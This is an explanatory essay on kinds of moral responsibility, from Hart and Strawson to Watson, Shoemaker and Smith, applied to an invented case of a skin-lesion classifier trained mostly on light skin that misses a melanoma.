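# Attributability, answerability and accountability: kinds of responsibility and how they apply to machine learning systems and datasets

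## What does it mean to be responsible for what a machine learning system does?

A person is morally responsible for their conduct when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts itself to many examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. When such software harms someone, for example because a risk score misleads a judge or a diagnostic tool misses a cancer, people ask who is responsible.

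Two people can answer this question differently without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several meanings. Even within moral responsibility, philosophers distinguish attributability (the act shows something about the person's character), answerability (others can properly ask the person for their reasons) and accountability (others can properly resent or sanction the person). These distinctions rest on some older and simpler ones.

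### Four meanings of one word

*Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the different senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain. A story about a similar captain can illustrate the senses that matter most here.

Causal responsibility means only having helped to cause something, and it doesn't require a mind, so a storm can be responsible for the loss of a ship. Responsibility as a role or duty comes with a position and exists before anything goes wrong. A captain, for example, is responsible for the passengers' safety from the moment they board. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay. The ship's owners may have to compensate the families of the drowned, even though they were on shore that night. Moral responsibility makes blame appropriate. The captain deserves blame for the deaths if he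 chose to drink, knowing how many people depended on him.

Causal, moral and legal responsibility often do not coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but blaming them may be inappropriate. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, describes how people can be legally responsible without being morally responsible, and vice versa. Under English law, a person can commit an offence by causing polluting matter to enter controlled water even if they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, which Duff thinks is unjust. Conversely, someone who carelessly breaks a vase may deserve blame without being guilty of criminal damage, because that offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness.

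Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes. A hospital board that asks "who is responsible for this tool?" before buying it wants to know whose job it will be, but after a death the same question is about fault.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

A person is morally responsible for an action if they have certain capacities and exercised them in doing it. Holding someone responsible means responding to them as responsible, usually by blaming them. Either can happen without the other, since a person may deserve blame for something nobody discovers, and a crowd may blame someone innocent.

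P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) approaches responsibility through the ways people respond to each other's conduct. Strawson asks the reader to imagine someone treading on their hand. The pain may be the same whether the other person slipped while trying to help or acted out of contempt, but only the contempt calls for resentment. Strawson's term for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings is "reactive attitudes". They respond to quality of will, meaning what a person's conduct shows about their regard for others. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, specifies that this will can be good, ill or indifferent. In software, indifference is the main concern. Few people who build medical tools wish patients harm, and a complaint against them is more likely to be that they did not care enough to check.

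On one reading of Strawson, facts about who is responsible depend on the practice of holding people responsible. Critics object that no community's habits of blame could then be criticised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace replies that these facts do depend on the practice, but that the practice includes a commitment to fairness, which gives grounds for criticising particular acts of blame.

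Strawson also sorted the pleas people make to deflect resentment into two kinds, which Gary Watson called excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", shows that this act does not count against the person, though others can still blame him for other things. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", shows that others cannot sensibly blame the person at all, either temporarily or permanently. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt agent, treating them as someone to manage, cure or train. Someone who offers a justification, by contrast, admits to acting on purpose but claims to have been right. Duff's example is a driver who steers into a parked car because a small boy has run into the road.

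### Control and knowledge

Most excuses deny either control or knowledge. In Duff's example, the narrator knocks over a valuable vase while walking down a hall. If a running child shoved him into it, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind a door he was opening, he didn't know it was there and couldn't have been expected to. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) traces these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle.

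John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account says that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control when their action comes from a process that is their own and that responds, in an understandable pattern, to reasons for acting otherwise. A hypnotised person lacks it, since they would do the same whatever reasons there were. A person can have guidance control even if they could not have done anything else.

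The knowledge condition is harder to apply, because a person can be at fault for their own ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* uses the example of a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft, is engaged. If the pilot is to blame for not knowing, the pilot is also to blame for the take-off. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it traces blame to an earlier moment when the person met the conditions for responsibility. They disagree about how far back to look and what they must find there. Neil Levy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that blame must always originate in an act the person did while consciously believing it was wrong, and they accept that such acts are rare or hard to identify. Others think it is enough that the person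 was capable of realising what they were doing. Blame in many cases of negligence, including many in software, depends on which view is right.

What a person should have known also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread far faster than expected. Worms were almost unknown then, so the programmer was arguably not negligent, but a programmer who did the same today would not have that excuse.

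### How a machine learning system is made

An invented case shows where these conditions apply. A company sells a classifier, a program that labels photographs of skin lesions either "benign" or "suspicious". The developer trained it mostly on pictures of light skin. At a hospital that bought the classifier, a doctor photographs a lesion on a patient with dark skin. The classifier labels it "benign" and the patient goes home, but the lesion is a melanoma, an aggressive form of skin cancer.

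The case is realistic. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) finds that many freely accessible image collections mostly show lighter skin, types I to III on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. In a study reviewed in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), Patel Housley and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Its sensitivity for melanoma (the share of real cases it caught) was significantly lower on darker skin. However, in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested a newer general-purpose model on 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, and found no systematic decline on darker skin. They did not recommend using it on its own for diagnosis. From magnified images alone, it correctly classified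 lesions as malignant or benign only 56% of the time.

Making such a tool begins with framing the problem. The developer's managers decide what the classifier is for, which patients it should serve and what it should output, ideally with advice from dermatologists. If they describe the patients as "adults with a suspicious mole" and don't mention skin tone, everyone who later works on the tool starts from a description that leaves it out.

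The data curator then decides which images to collect, or more often which existing collections to use. Sampling the population faithfully doesn't guarantee a good result. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfectly drawn sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for that group.

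Each image also needs a label giving the right answer. The developer decides what counts as right, such as a biopsy result or an opinion formed from the photograph, and a labelling contractor's staff label each image accordingly. Bad labels and missing images need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women and it improves. A colleague tries the same approach with a program that rates job applicants, but it doesn't improve because the human ratings it learns from are skewed against women. If the contractor's staff in the melanoma case could not recognise the disease on dark skin, more pictures labelled by the same people would not have helped.

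The developer's engineers choose the type of model and the measure of success. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its parts, to reduce error on the examples. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the aim of training is to find the function f that minimises E[J(f(x), y)], where x is an image, y its label, J the penalty for a wrong answer and E the average over the training data. Because this is an average, rare cases have little effect on it. The engineers may also set the threshold. If the model outputs a probability of cancer, someone must decide whether 10% or 30% is enough to call an image "suspicious". A lower threshold catches more melanomas but sends more healthy people for biopsies.

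The developer decides which images to hold back from training for testing and which results to report, and both choices can hide the problem. Suppose 95 of every 100 test images show light skin, and the classifier gets 97% of those right but only 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still just over 95%. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) finds that the literature on examining skin under magnification rarely reports sensitivity or diagnostic failure by skin type. In *Audience* (2023), the US standards agency NIST recommends that the people who verify a model be separate from those who build it.

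At deployment, the hospital decides whether to buy the system, which patients to use it for, and how far staff may rely on its output. The doctor decides what to do about each result. Afterwards somebody has to watch for failures, and this is often where the division of labour between developer and hospital is least clear. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life. In October 2026, finalising it was still on the agency's list of priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

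The invented company does everything up to the sale itself or through its contractor. Real supply chains can be longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. The company might instead have adapted a general model that another firm trained on data the company never saw.

### Several questions about one missed melanoma

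Asking who is responsible in the causal sense produces a long and not very useful list. The curator, the contractor, the developer, the hospital, the doctor and the classifier all contributed. Even the patient contributed, by trusting the all-clear and not seeking a second opinion.

Responsibility as a role belongs to whoever had the job of checking the tool on dark skin. NIST's *Appendix A* lists the tasks of designers, developers, deployers, purchasers and others, and uses "responsible" for this kind of duty. A contract or job description may name the person. If nobody had the job, the complaint shifts to whoever should have assigned it.

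A lawyer for the patient will want to know who must pay. That depends on the law where the hospital is, and a court could order the developer or the hospital to pay without finding that anyone there behaved badly.

Moral responsibility has to be assessed person by person. No one chose the verdict on this patient's lesion, so we have to look at earlier choices that someone did control. The contractor's staff controlled the labels, and they have a good excuse if the labels were accurate and they never saw the collection as a whole. The curator controlled the mix of images. A curator who warned the developer about the gap is in a very different position from one who never looked, and whether the one who never looked is to blame depends on the dispute over ignorance. That curator is perhaps not to blame if blame must trace back to a conscious wrong, but very probably is if the capacity to notice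 is enough, given how much researchers have published on the subject.

The developer is more to blame if its managers knew about the gap and sold the tool for all patients anyway. The hospital could have asked for results by skin type before buying. How much the doctor is to blame depends on what the hospital passed on, and on whether the doctor had suspicions but dropped them when the screen showed "benign". People tend to rely too much or too little on automated systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, but because this tendency is known, a hospital can train its staff to resist it. The classifier is exempt from blame, but engineers can retrain it or the hospital can withdraw it.

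Each person may have a partial excuse. Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands when people's contributions are hard to separate. They speak of a responsibility gap when it seems someone should be responsible but no one meets the conditions.

The patient has a claim on the others and may want money for treatment. The patient may also want the doctor to explain the decision, or the company to admit that it knew. A settlement could cover every bill and still leave the patient with no explanation and good reason to keep resenting the company.

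## How do attributability, answerability and accountability differ?

Suppose a manager at the company in the melanoma case knew how poorly the classifier did on dark skin, but sold it for all patients anyway to meet a sales target. People may think less of the manager as a person. The manager may regret the choice as a bad decision, and other managers may criticise it. The patient may be angry. Everyone is treating the manager as responsible, but they are reacting to different things. For some people and some actions, only one or two of these reactions make sense.

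### Watson's two faces

Gary Watson wrote *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) partly in reply to Susan Wolf, who had criticised what she called Real Self views. These hold that people are responsible for what comes from their real selves, or roughly, for what they do when their values govern what they want and do. Such views explain why we don't blame someone who acts under hypnosis or from a compulsion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf objected that they ignore how people came to have their values. A man whose parents brutalised him may grow up with cruel values and act on them without hesitation. His cruelty belongs to his real self, but Wolf thought that saying so was only a superficial kind of blame. In her view, full blame also requires that he was able to form his values in the light of what is true and good, which his childhood may have prevented.

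Watson agreed that responsibility involves more than tracing an act to someone's values, but denied that the tracing is superficial. People show what they stand for when they act on their values, and this matters a great deal to anyone who has to live with them. Watson called this aspect of responsibility attributability. It involves "aretaic" judgements, from the Greek word for excellence or virtue, such as judging someone brave, petty, generous or cowardly from what they did.

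The other face, accountability, is a social practice in which people demand certain conduct from one another and respond adversely when they don't get it. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's close summary of the paper, describes how Watson separated the two faces using an example from Peter van Inwagen, who had accused a colleague of inconsistency for denying that people are morally responsible while calling somebody's action "shoddy". In Watson's view, calling an action shoddy already blames the person, in the sense of finding a fault in them. Thinking that the person deserves adverse treatment for it is a further step. So the colleague can consistently call the action shoddy and deny that the person deserves adverse treatment, but cannot also deny every kind of responsibility.

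Control matters more to accountability because of fairness. Watson regards the adverse responses as sanctions, and thinks it unfair to sanction people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. On this view, we should hold people accountable only for what they could have avoided. According to Levy's summary of Watson's test in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable for an action if it is fair to sanction or benefit them for it.

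This argument doesn't apply to aretaic judgements, because they involve no demand or sanction. A lack of control matters to them only as a sign that the conduct wasn't really the person's own. If a hypnotist makes a man steal, punishing the man would be unfair because he couldn't help it. Calling him dishonest would also be a mistake, but because the theft came from the hypnotist's aims and isn't evidence of the man's own.

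Aretaic judgements, such as the judgement that a man is a coward, are not sanctions, even though a reputation for cowardice is unpleasant. Hieronymi (2019) distinguishes sanctions from other bad consequences. A sanction is a bad consequence that some person or body has attached to a violation, and because someone attached it, we can ask whether that was fair. A hangover is a bad consequence of drinking too much, and having to clean the kitchen is a bad consequence of giving a dinner party, but neither is a sanction. People who notice that a man is a coward have not attached anything to his cowardice either, even if he suffers from their noticing.

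Accountability also involves other people. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's description of responsibility as a three-part relation, in which someone is responsible to others for something. Anyone can privately judge that the manager is callous, but a person who demands an apology needs the authority to demand it, and has to consider what sanction would be appropriate if the manager refuses. Watson thought that who has this authority and which sanctions are appropriate vary from one practice to another. Both would presumably differ between a regulator, a patient and a stranger reading the news.

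In the aretaic sense, judging that the manager acted callously is already more or less blaming the manager. In the accountability sense, however, the patient could judge that the manager deserves blame and then decide not to blame anyone, perhaps from exhaustion or mercy.

Watson can use this distinction to explain why Wolf's objection is attractive without accepting all of it. The man's terrible childhood does not make him any less cruel. But if his upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to learn to respect the standards that others apply to him, it may be unfair to hold him to them fully. Watson thinks that pity in such cases leads us to hold back demands and sanctions without changing our judgement of his character.

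The idea that blame is a sanction is the weakest part of the account. The Fourth Heaven objects that people blame the dead, who can't feel it, and the thick-skinned, who don't care. If blame can be appropriate when it can't hurt the person blamed, then a principle about when it is fair to hurt people can't fully explain when blame is appropriate. Watson acknowledged that the account was very incomplete.

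### The trouble with "quality of will"

David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) starts from emotions instead of sanctions. It adds answerability as a third kind of responsibility, which Shoemaker had distinguished from the other two in a 2011 article. The theory revises Strawson's view that the reactive attitudes respond to quality of will.

In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker (2018) identifies two problems with Strawson's version. The first is that Strawson never made clear what "will" means. Later philosophers have interpreted it as a person's character, their judgement about what there is reason to do, or their regard for other people. In *Qualities of Will*, Shoemaker (2014) discusses T. M. Scanlon as a defender of the second interpretation, and Nomy Arpaly and Michael McKenna in connection with the third.

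The second problem is that Strawson treats will as all or nothing. Someone either has the relevant kind of will, and is open to all the reactive attitudes, or lacks it and is exempt. But Watson pointed out that people Strawson would exempt often seem to show ill will: "a psychotic can be hostile, a sociopath indifferent". If resentment is simply a response to ill will, it's unclear why these people should be exempt.

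Shoemaker thinks we have mixed reactions to "marginal" agents, his term for people at the edge of the community of those we hold responsible. They include people with moderate or advanced Alzheimer's disease, clinical depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism, psychopathy or an intellectual disability, and people with terrible upbringings. For example, a woman with Alzheimer's may be unable to make sensible decisions about her future, so her family stop criticising the ones she makes, but they may still notice and value her kindness. Most earlier theories put each of these people wholly inside the community or, more often, wholly outside it. Shoemaker proposes that the mixed reactions are correct, because someone can be responsible in one way and not in another.

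To distinguish kinds of responsibility, Shoemaker sorts the emotions with which people respond to each other. He focuses on what he calls sentiments, which he takes to be common to all human cultures and which can persist even when a person judges them out of place. A sentiment combines a feeling, a way of seeing its object and a tendency to act. Fear, for example, feels unpleasant, involves seeing something as dangerous and makes people want to get away. Shoemaker tells sentiments apart mainly by what they incline people to do.

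An emotion "fits" when its object really is the way the emotion presents it. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, explains this with jokes. Amusement presents something as funny, so it fits a good joke told at a funeral, even though the mourners shouldn't laugh. The number of people who are amused doesn't settle what is funny either, since we can sensibly insist that a popular comedian isn't funny. In the same way, whether anger at someone fits is a different question from whether showing it would be kind or useful, or how many people share it.

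Fit also differs from how harshly a person deserves to be treated. According to Abelson's (2016) review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker allows that the severity someone deserves might depend on free will, but holds that whether they are responsible does not. The book can therefore offer a theory of responsibility while mostly setting aside the free will debate. Abelson notes that this won't satisfy everyone, since critics may say that people's tendency to get angry at slights doesn't show that they ought to.

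### Character, judgement and regard

Shoemaker finds three families of sentiment, each built around a contrasting pair. Bennett (2019), in *Shoemaker on Sentiments and Quality of Will*, sets out what each emotion inclines people to do. Together with the capacities that Shoemaker thinks each kind of responsibility requires, this gives the following outline:

| | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
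|---|---|---|---|
| What people assess | Character | Judgement | Regard for others |
| Positive emotion, and what it inclines people to do | Admiration: emulate the person | Pride: keep judging in the same way | Gratitude: return the goodwill |
| Negative emotion, and what it inclines people to do | Disdain: be superior to the person | Regret: change how they judge | Anger: protest, and seek acknowledgement |
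| Capacity required | Cares and commitments that make up a character | Weighing reasons for acting against reasons for not acting | Empathy |
| What defeats it | Having no such character; in a single case, acting from mere compulsion | Being unable to see any reason for not acting | Being unable to see others' interests as reasons or to feel with them |

Attributability depends on what Shoemaker calls the deep self. Earlier philosophers tended to identify the deep self with a single part of a person's psychology, but Shoemaker includes both cares and commitments. Cares are emotional dispositions. A father who cares about his daughter is frightened when she is in danger and happy when she does well, whether or not he has ever thought about why she matters. Commitments are a person's views about what is worth doing. Cares and commitments usually come in clusters, in which they strengthen and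 restrain each other, and we ordinarily call these clusters character traits.

Animals and very young children may not have characters in this sense, so admiration and disdain aren't appropriate responses to them. An adult may also do something that doesn't come from their character, such as washing their hands repeatedly because of a compulsion. But Talbert (2016), reviewing *Responsibility from the Margins*, notes that not all compulsive disorders work this way. In scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, people are obsessed with doing right, and the obsession can fit how they see themselves. What they do because of it may then express their character.

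A person can have a character without being able to recognise moral reasons. Someone can be cruel without being able to understand what is wrong with cruelty, and disdain for them would still be fitting. Shoemaker agrees with Watson that real moral criticism can apply to people even if they couldn't have formed better values.

Answerability concerns a person's judgement about reasons. In Shoemaker's view, when we ask why someone did a thing, we are also asking why they did it instead of not doing it. If someone asks the manager "Why did you sell it for all patients?", the manager has to explain why meeting a target outweighed the case for waiting, not just that there was a target. Someone who cannot see any considerations against an action as reasons hasn't judged one course to be better than another, so others have no comparison to assess as good or bad. Such a person lacks the capacity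 for answerability, even if they can explain fluently what attracted them to the action.

Regret has the same structure. A person who regrets a decision wishes they had taken the alternative, which makes sense only if they could have seen its appeal at the time. This pair of emotions is about one's own decisions, whereas people usually admire, or are angry with, somebody else. Shoemaker's explanation is that people are interested in how others decide mostly because they want to decide better themselves. Other people's judgements do provoke related reactions, including approval, disappointment, irritation and disapproval, but these can be quite cool. For example, a chess coach who tells a player that giving up the bishop was a mistake is criticising the player's judgement, without being angry or suggesting that the player is a bad person.

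Accountability concerns regard, which means taking other people seriously. Anger is a fitting response to someone who has slighted another person through poor regard for them. Shoemaker speaks of slights instead of wrongs because he thinks anger can fit conduct that breaks no moral rule. A guest who eats an elaborate dinner and leaves without a word to the cook may not have violated anyone's rights, but has slighted the cook.

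Anger in this sense is also an attempt to communicate. The angry person wants the slighter to acknowledge what they did by seeing it from the point of view of the person they slighted. Talbert quotes Shoemaker's description of the aim as "making the slighter fully aware of what he has done". The demand makes sense only if the slighter can understand it and respond, which requires empathy. For Shoemaker, this means being able to see another person's interests as possible reasons for oneself and to come to feel what they feel. Knowing what others feel is not enough because, as Shoemaker remarks, a psychopath may pay close attention to what causes someone pain in order to cause more of it.

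Shoemaker describes regard as a way of perceiving people that does not depend on judging reasons. Accountability is therefore separate from answerability. For example, a person may conclude after careful thought that a friend's feelings should count and still fail to notice that the friend is crying.

The theory also raises the question of what kind of control the control condition requires. Philosophers have usually taken it to be voluntary control, which people exercise when they choose to do something. But people don't choose most of their attitudes. In the melanoma case, a curator who never thought about patients with dark skin probably didn't choose to be indifferent to them. *Empathic Control?* (Shoemaker, 2022) describes how philosophers have come to recognise a second type, evaluative control, which people have over attitudes that depend on their judgements, and considers whether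 there is a third type that works through empathy.

In most cases all the capacities are present and the reactions occur together. *Three faces of responsibility?* (Watson, 2018), a commentary on Shoemaker's book, describes the three categories of reaction as overlapping. The manager is a typical example. The sale may reveal a callous character, it rested on a bad judgement about what mattered, and it slighted the patients. Someone furious with the manager might not be able to say which of these they are reacting to. Shoemaker turns to marginal agents because the reactions separate in their cases.

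### People who are responsible in some ways and not others

Psychopathy is the best-known case of attributability without accountability. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes it as a continuum with a conventional threshold for diagnosis. Its traits include manipulativeness, habitual lying and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. Shoemaker holds that psychopaths have characters, often bad ones, and that disdain for their cruelty is fitting. But he holds that they are not accountable, because they cannot take up a victim's point of view and so cannot give the kind of acknowledgement that an angry victim demands.

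Accounts of the theory differ on whether psychopaths are answerable. In his summary, Shoemaker places them among people who are attributable and answerable but not accountable, and adds that regret and pride may be fully appropriate for them. Talbert, citing Shoemaker's book, reports that they are proper targets of these responses only "in an attenuated sense". Abelson describes them as answerable to some degree. The book discusses psychopathy in two chapters, once alongside autism as a limit on regard and once alongside intellectual disability as an impairment of judgement.

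On the most plausible reading, psychopaths are answerable for some judgements but not others. A psychopath who cheats pensioners out of their savings can compare the likely profit with the risk of prison, so it makes sense to ask why he chose this scheme instead of a safer one, and he may regret having chosen badly. But on Shoemaker's account, he has serious difficulty seeing the pensioners' interests as reasons. Someone who asks why he didn't give more weight to their losses is criticising a comparison he may have been unable to make. This reading fits the summary, in which psychopaths are credited with only "certain" evaluative judgements. It also means that the summary's remark that regret may be fully appropriate is too strong, unless it applies only to judgements psychopaths can make.

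Shoemaker reaches a similar verdict about people with what he calls high-functioning autism, but for different reasons. He says some autistic people make good decisions once they have all the facts, but find it very hard to recognise some of those facts, especially ones that involve reading other people. If an autistic man keeps talking about trains because he can't tell that a colleague is getting upset, then on Shoemaker's view it isn't fitting to be angry at him for ignoring her. But he has cares and commitments and can weigh reasons, so if he decides to spend the department's budget on a model railway, his colleagues can ask him why and disapprove of his answer. The psychopath has almost the opposite difficulty, and may read the colleague's distress well but not be moved by it.

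Exempting someone from anger can harm them even when it seems generous, as Shoemaker (2022) discusses in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*. Most exemptions are limited in scope. For instance, people may stop holding a depressed friend to account for things that take motivation but still expect honesty. Yet those who withdraw resentment often withdraw affection and closeness too, and stop treating the person as someone who can make demands and be subject to them. Shoemaker cites the philosopher Jonathan Glover's conversations with violent patients at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England. Many described childhoods full of abuse and disrespect, and Shoemaker suggests that if a lack of recognition helps cause such disorders, denying people recognition again is a serious matter. He proposes separating accountability from the capacity for personal relationships, which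 Strawson had treated as the same thing. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) goes further and challenges the idea of tying responsibility to capacities.

Many adults with mild intellectual disabilities show a different combination. Shoemaker thinks they have characters and can empathise, but have an impaired ability to judge between reasons. Suppose a man with such a disability borrows his sister's bicycle without asking and leaves it out in the rain. It may not be fitting to criticise him for weighing the matter badly, but his sister can be angry and want him to see how upset she is. Talbert quotes Shoemaker's argument that the demand to "feel what he has done" may be entirely fitting, because it is a concrete appeal that doesn't rely on judgement. The theory implies that such a man is a more fitting target of anger than a psychopath,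 though many people would expect the opposite because the psychopath may be cleverer and more articulate.

One reaction can also be appropriate without another when nobody has an impairment. A considerate woman might knock a stranger's hat into a river on a whim, with no idea why and having never done anything like it before. The stranger would be right to be angry, because for a moment she treated him as though he didn't matter, but wrong to conclude that she is malicious. Shoemaker holds that she can be accountable for the act even though it isn't attributable to her. He makes a similar point about answerability, since considered judgements can also be out of character. He mentions impulsive people and people who act from unconditional love, for whom it may be unusual to act on an evaluative judgement at all.

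Watson and Shoemaker disagree about people with terrible childhoods. For Watson, a man's upbringing can make it unfair to hold him accountable. According to Abelson, Shoemaker thinks that a person's history is useful only as evidence of what they are like now. If the man is capable of empathy and has slighted someone, anger at him is fitting, whatever his past. If abuse destroyed his capacity for empathy, anger isn't fitting, because he now lacks that capacity. Pity could still be a reason to treat him gently, since Shoemaker separates how severely someone deserves to be treated from whether they are responsible.

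### Why one quality of will is not enough

These cases also support Shoemaker's argument against a single interpretation of "will". If it meant only character, a thoroughly cruel psychopath would be as open to anger as anyone else, and the woman who knocked the hat into the river would not be open to it at all. If it meant only judgement, the man who took the bicycle would be exempt from both his sister's anger and criticism of his reasoning. If it meant only regard, nobody could disdain the psychopath for being cruel or criticise the autistic man for spending the budget badly.

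Shoemaker considers abandoning quality of will altogether, but finds it more plausible to accept all three interpretations of it and assign each to its own set of reactions. His argument depends on the reactions being roughly as he describes them. Someone who thinks anger at a psychopath is fully appropriate has less need for a theory that explains why such anger is not fully appropriate.

Shoemaker also makes the stronger claim that none of the three kinds of responsibility is necessary for another. His cases support this to different degrees. The autistic man can be answerable without being accountable, and the man with the bicycle can be accountable without being answerable. The case of the woman by the river shows only that someone can be accountable for a single act that isn't attributable to her, since she does have a character, which the act failed to express. It would take a different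 example to show that someone with no cares or commitments of their own could have real regard for others, and such a person is hard to imagine.

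## Are these three kinds of responsibility or only one?

Shoemaker links attributability to character, answerability to judgement and accountability to regard. Some philosophers reply that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. On their view, admiring a person's courage, criticising their decision and resenting their insult are all responses to how that person weighed reasons.

### A single test

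In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tied moral criticism to what he called judgement-sensitive attitudes. A fully rational person would have such an attitude when they judged there was good enough reason for it, and would lose it when they judged there wasn't. Fear and belief are judgement-sensitive, but hunger isn't, because judging that there is no good reason to eat doesn't stop a person being hungry.

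Angela Smith turned this idea into what she calls the rational relations view. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), she says a person is responsible for something if and only if it has a rational connection to their evaluative judgements, meaning their judgements about what counts as a reason for what. She thinks blaming someone always involves demanding, at least implicitly, that they justify themselves. This demand makes sense only for things that could rest on the person's reasons. A man who is asked why he is so short can explain his height by mentioning his parents, but he can't justify it, so he isn't responsible for it.

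The test covers more than deliberate actions. Fears, desires and beliefs usually reflect what a person takes to be a reason, and so does much of what they notice or forget. A host who never notices that one guest has had nothing to eat may be showing how little that guest matters to him. He can be answerable for this even if he hasn't thought about his reasons and nobody is in a position to demand them. Being answerable doesn't mean being at fault. A woman is answerable for ordering tea instead of coffee, but nobody has grounds to criticise her morally unless she broke a moral norm by doing so. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith extends the test to non-moral responses too, so on her view a chess coach's criticism has the same basis as a patient's anger.

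Scanlon later moved away from parts of this view. Smith reports that his *Moral Dimensions* (2008) puts more weight on what conduct means for people's relationships and no longer ties moral appraisal to a demand for justification. Smith did not make these changes to her own view. In *Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2020) credits her with the best version of the view that all responsibility is answerability.

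The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Scanlon and Smith with several others as "attributionists". They hold that if conduct reflects a person's judgements in the right way, others can fully blame the person for it. They don't accept as an excuse that the person had a terrible upbringing, had no control over the attitude, or couldn't have been expected to see that it was wrong. Neil Levy and other critics object that such blame is little more than a low mark for character. Smith calls this a misconception, since someone who demands a justification does much more than give a mark.

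### Fearing spiders and loving a murderer

Smith was replying to Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and she borrowed its title. Shoemaker had argued that Scanlon's approach conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. To separate attributability from answerability, he looked for things that reflect on a person but that nobody could sensibly ask the person to justify.

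One of Shoemaker's examples is a man who is afraid of spiders but sincerely believes that they are harmless. On Smith's view, the fear involves a judgement that spiders are dangerous, so others can ask him to justify the fear as well as the belief. But he doesn't judge that holding conflicting attitudes is a good idea, so it would be senseless to ask him to justify the conflict. People still criticise him as irrational. Shoemaker concluded that the irrationality is attributable to the man although he isn't answerable for it.

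Smith agrees that the man isn't answerable for the conflict between his fear and his belief as a separate thing, but she denies that anyone was criticising him for that. She compares irrationality with racism. If a woman despises people of other races and refuses to hire them, she is responsible for her contempt and for her refusals, and it would be odd to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. Shoemaker pointed out that contempt is objectionable in itself, whereas neither the fear nor the belief has to be. Smith answers that one of the two must be mistaken, even if the critic doesn't know which. This seems right, because someone who points out the conflict is asking the man to reconsider both attitudes and give one up, which is a request about his reasons.

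The case of the serial killer's mother is more difficult. She judges that her son is a worthless human being but can't stop caring about him. Shoemaker gives a similar example of a woman who still cares about a former partner who treated her horribly. He thinks deep emotional commitments like these don't rest on reasons, so asking the mother to justify hers would be pointless, but her love still shows something about who she is.

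Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons for her love. A woman who gave her son up for adoption at birth and never saw him again presumably wouldn't feel the same way. The mother's love is a response to the years she and her son spent together, and people who are asked about their deepest attachments can usually say something in their defence. She may also unknowingly see their shared past as a reason, just as someone who sincerely holds egalitarian beliefs may still take a stranger's race as a reason not to trust him.

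This doesn't establish as much as Smith needs. The mother's love depends on the past, but so does her accent, and an accent doesn't rest on a judgement. Shoemaker makes roughly this point when he says that the shared history may explain her love without being her reason for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often invent justifications for their moral attitudes afterwards, which seems to favour Shoemaker, but Smith replies that the quick intuitions Haidt describes might themselves contain evaluative judgements. She admits that she can't prove her reading of such cases, and that examples alone won't resolve the disagreement.

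Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith's side without assuming that the mother has hidden reasons. He borrows G. E. M. Anscombe's observation that a person can accept the question "Why?" as fair and still have no answer. A petty thief might say "I just felt like it". He hasn't justified the theft, but he has accepted the question, whereas a woman who took something believing it was hers would reject it. People ask "Why?" to find out someone's reasons, but also to make the person defend or disown what they did. The thief can't undo the theft, but he can admit that he had no good reason for it. The mother can admit the same about her love, which is why her love differs from a sneeze.

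Someone might object that the thief could have acted differently, whereas the mother can't stop loving her son. Hubbs answers that this objection assumes people are responsible only for what they control, which Scanlon and Smith deny.

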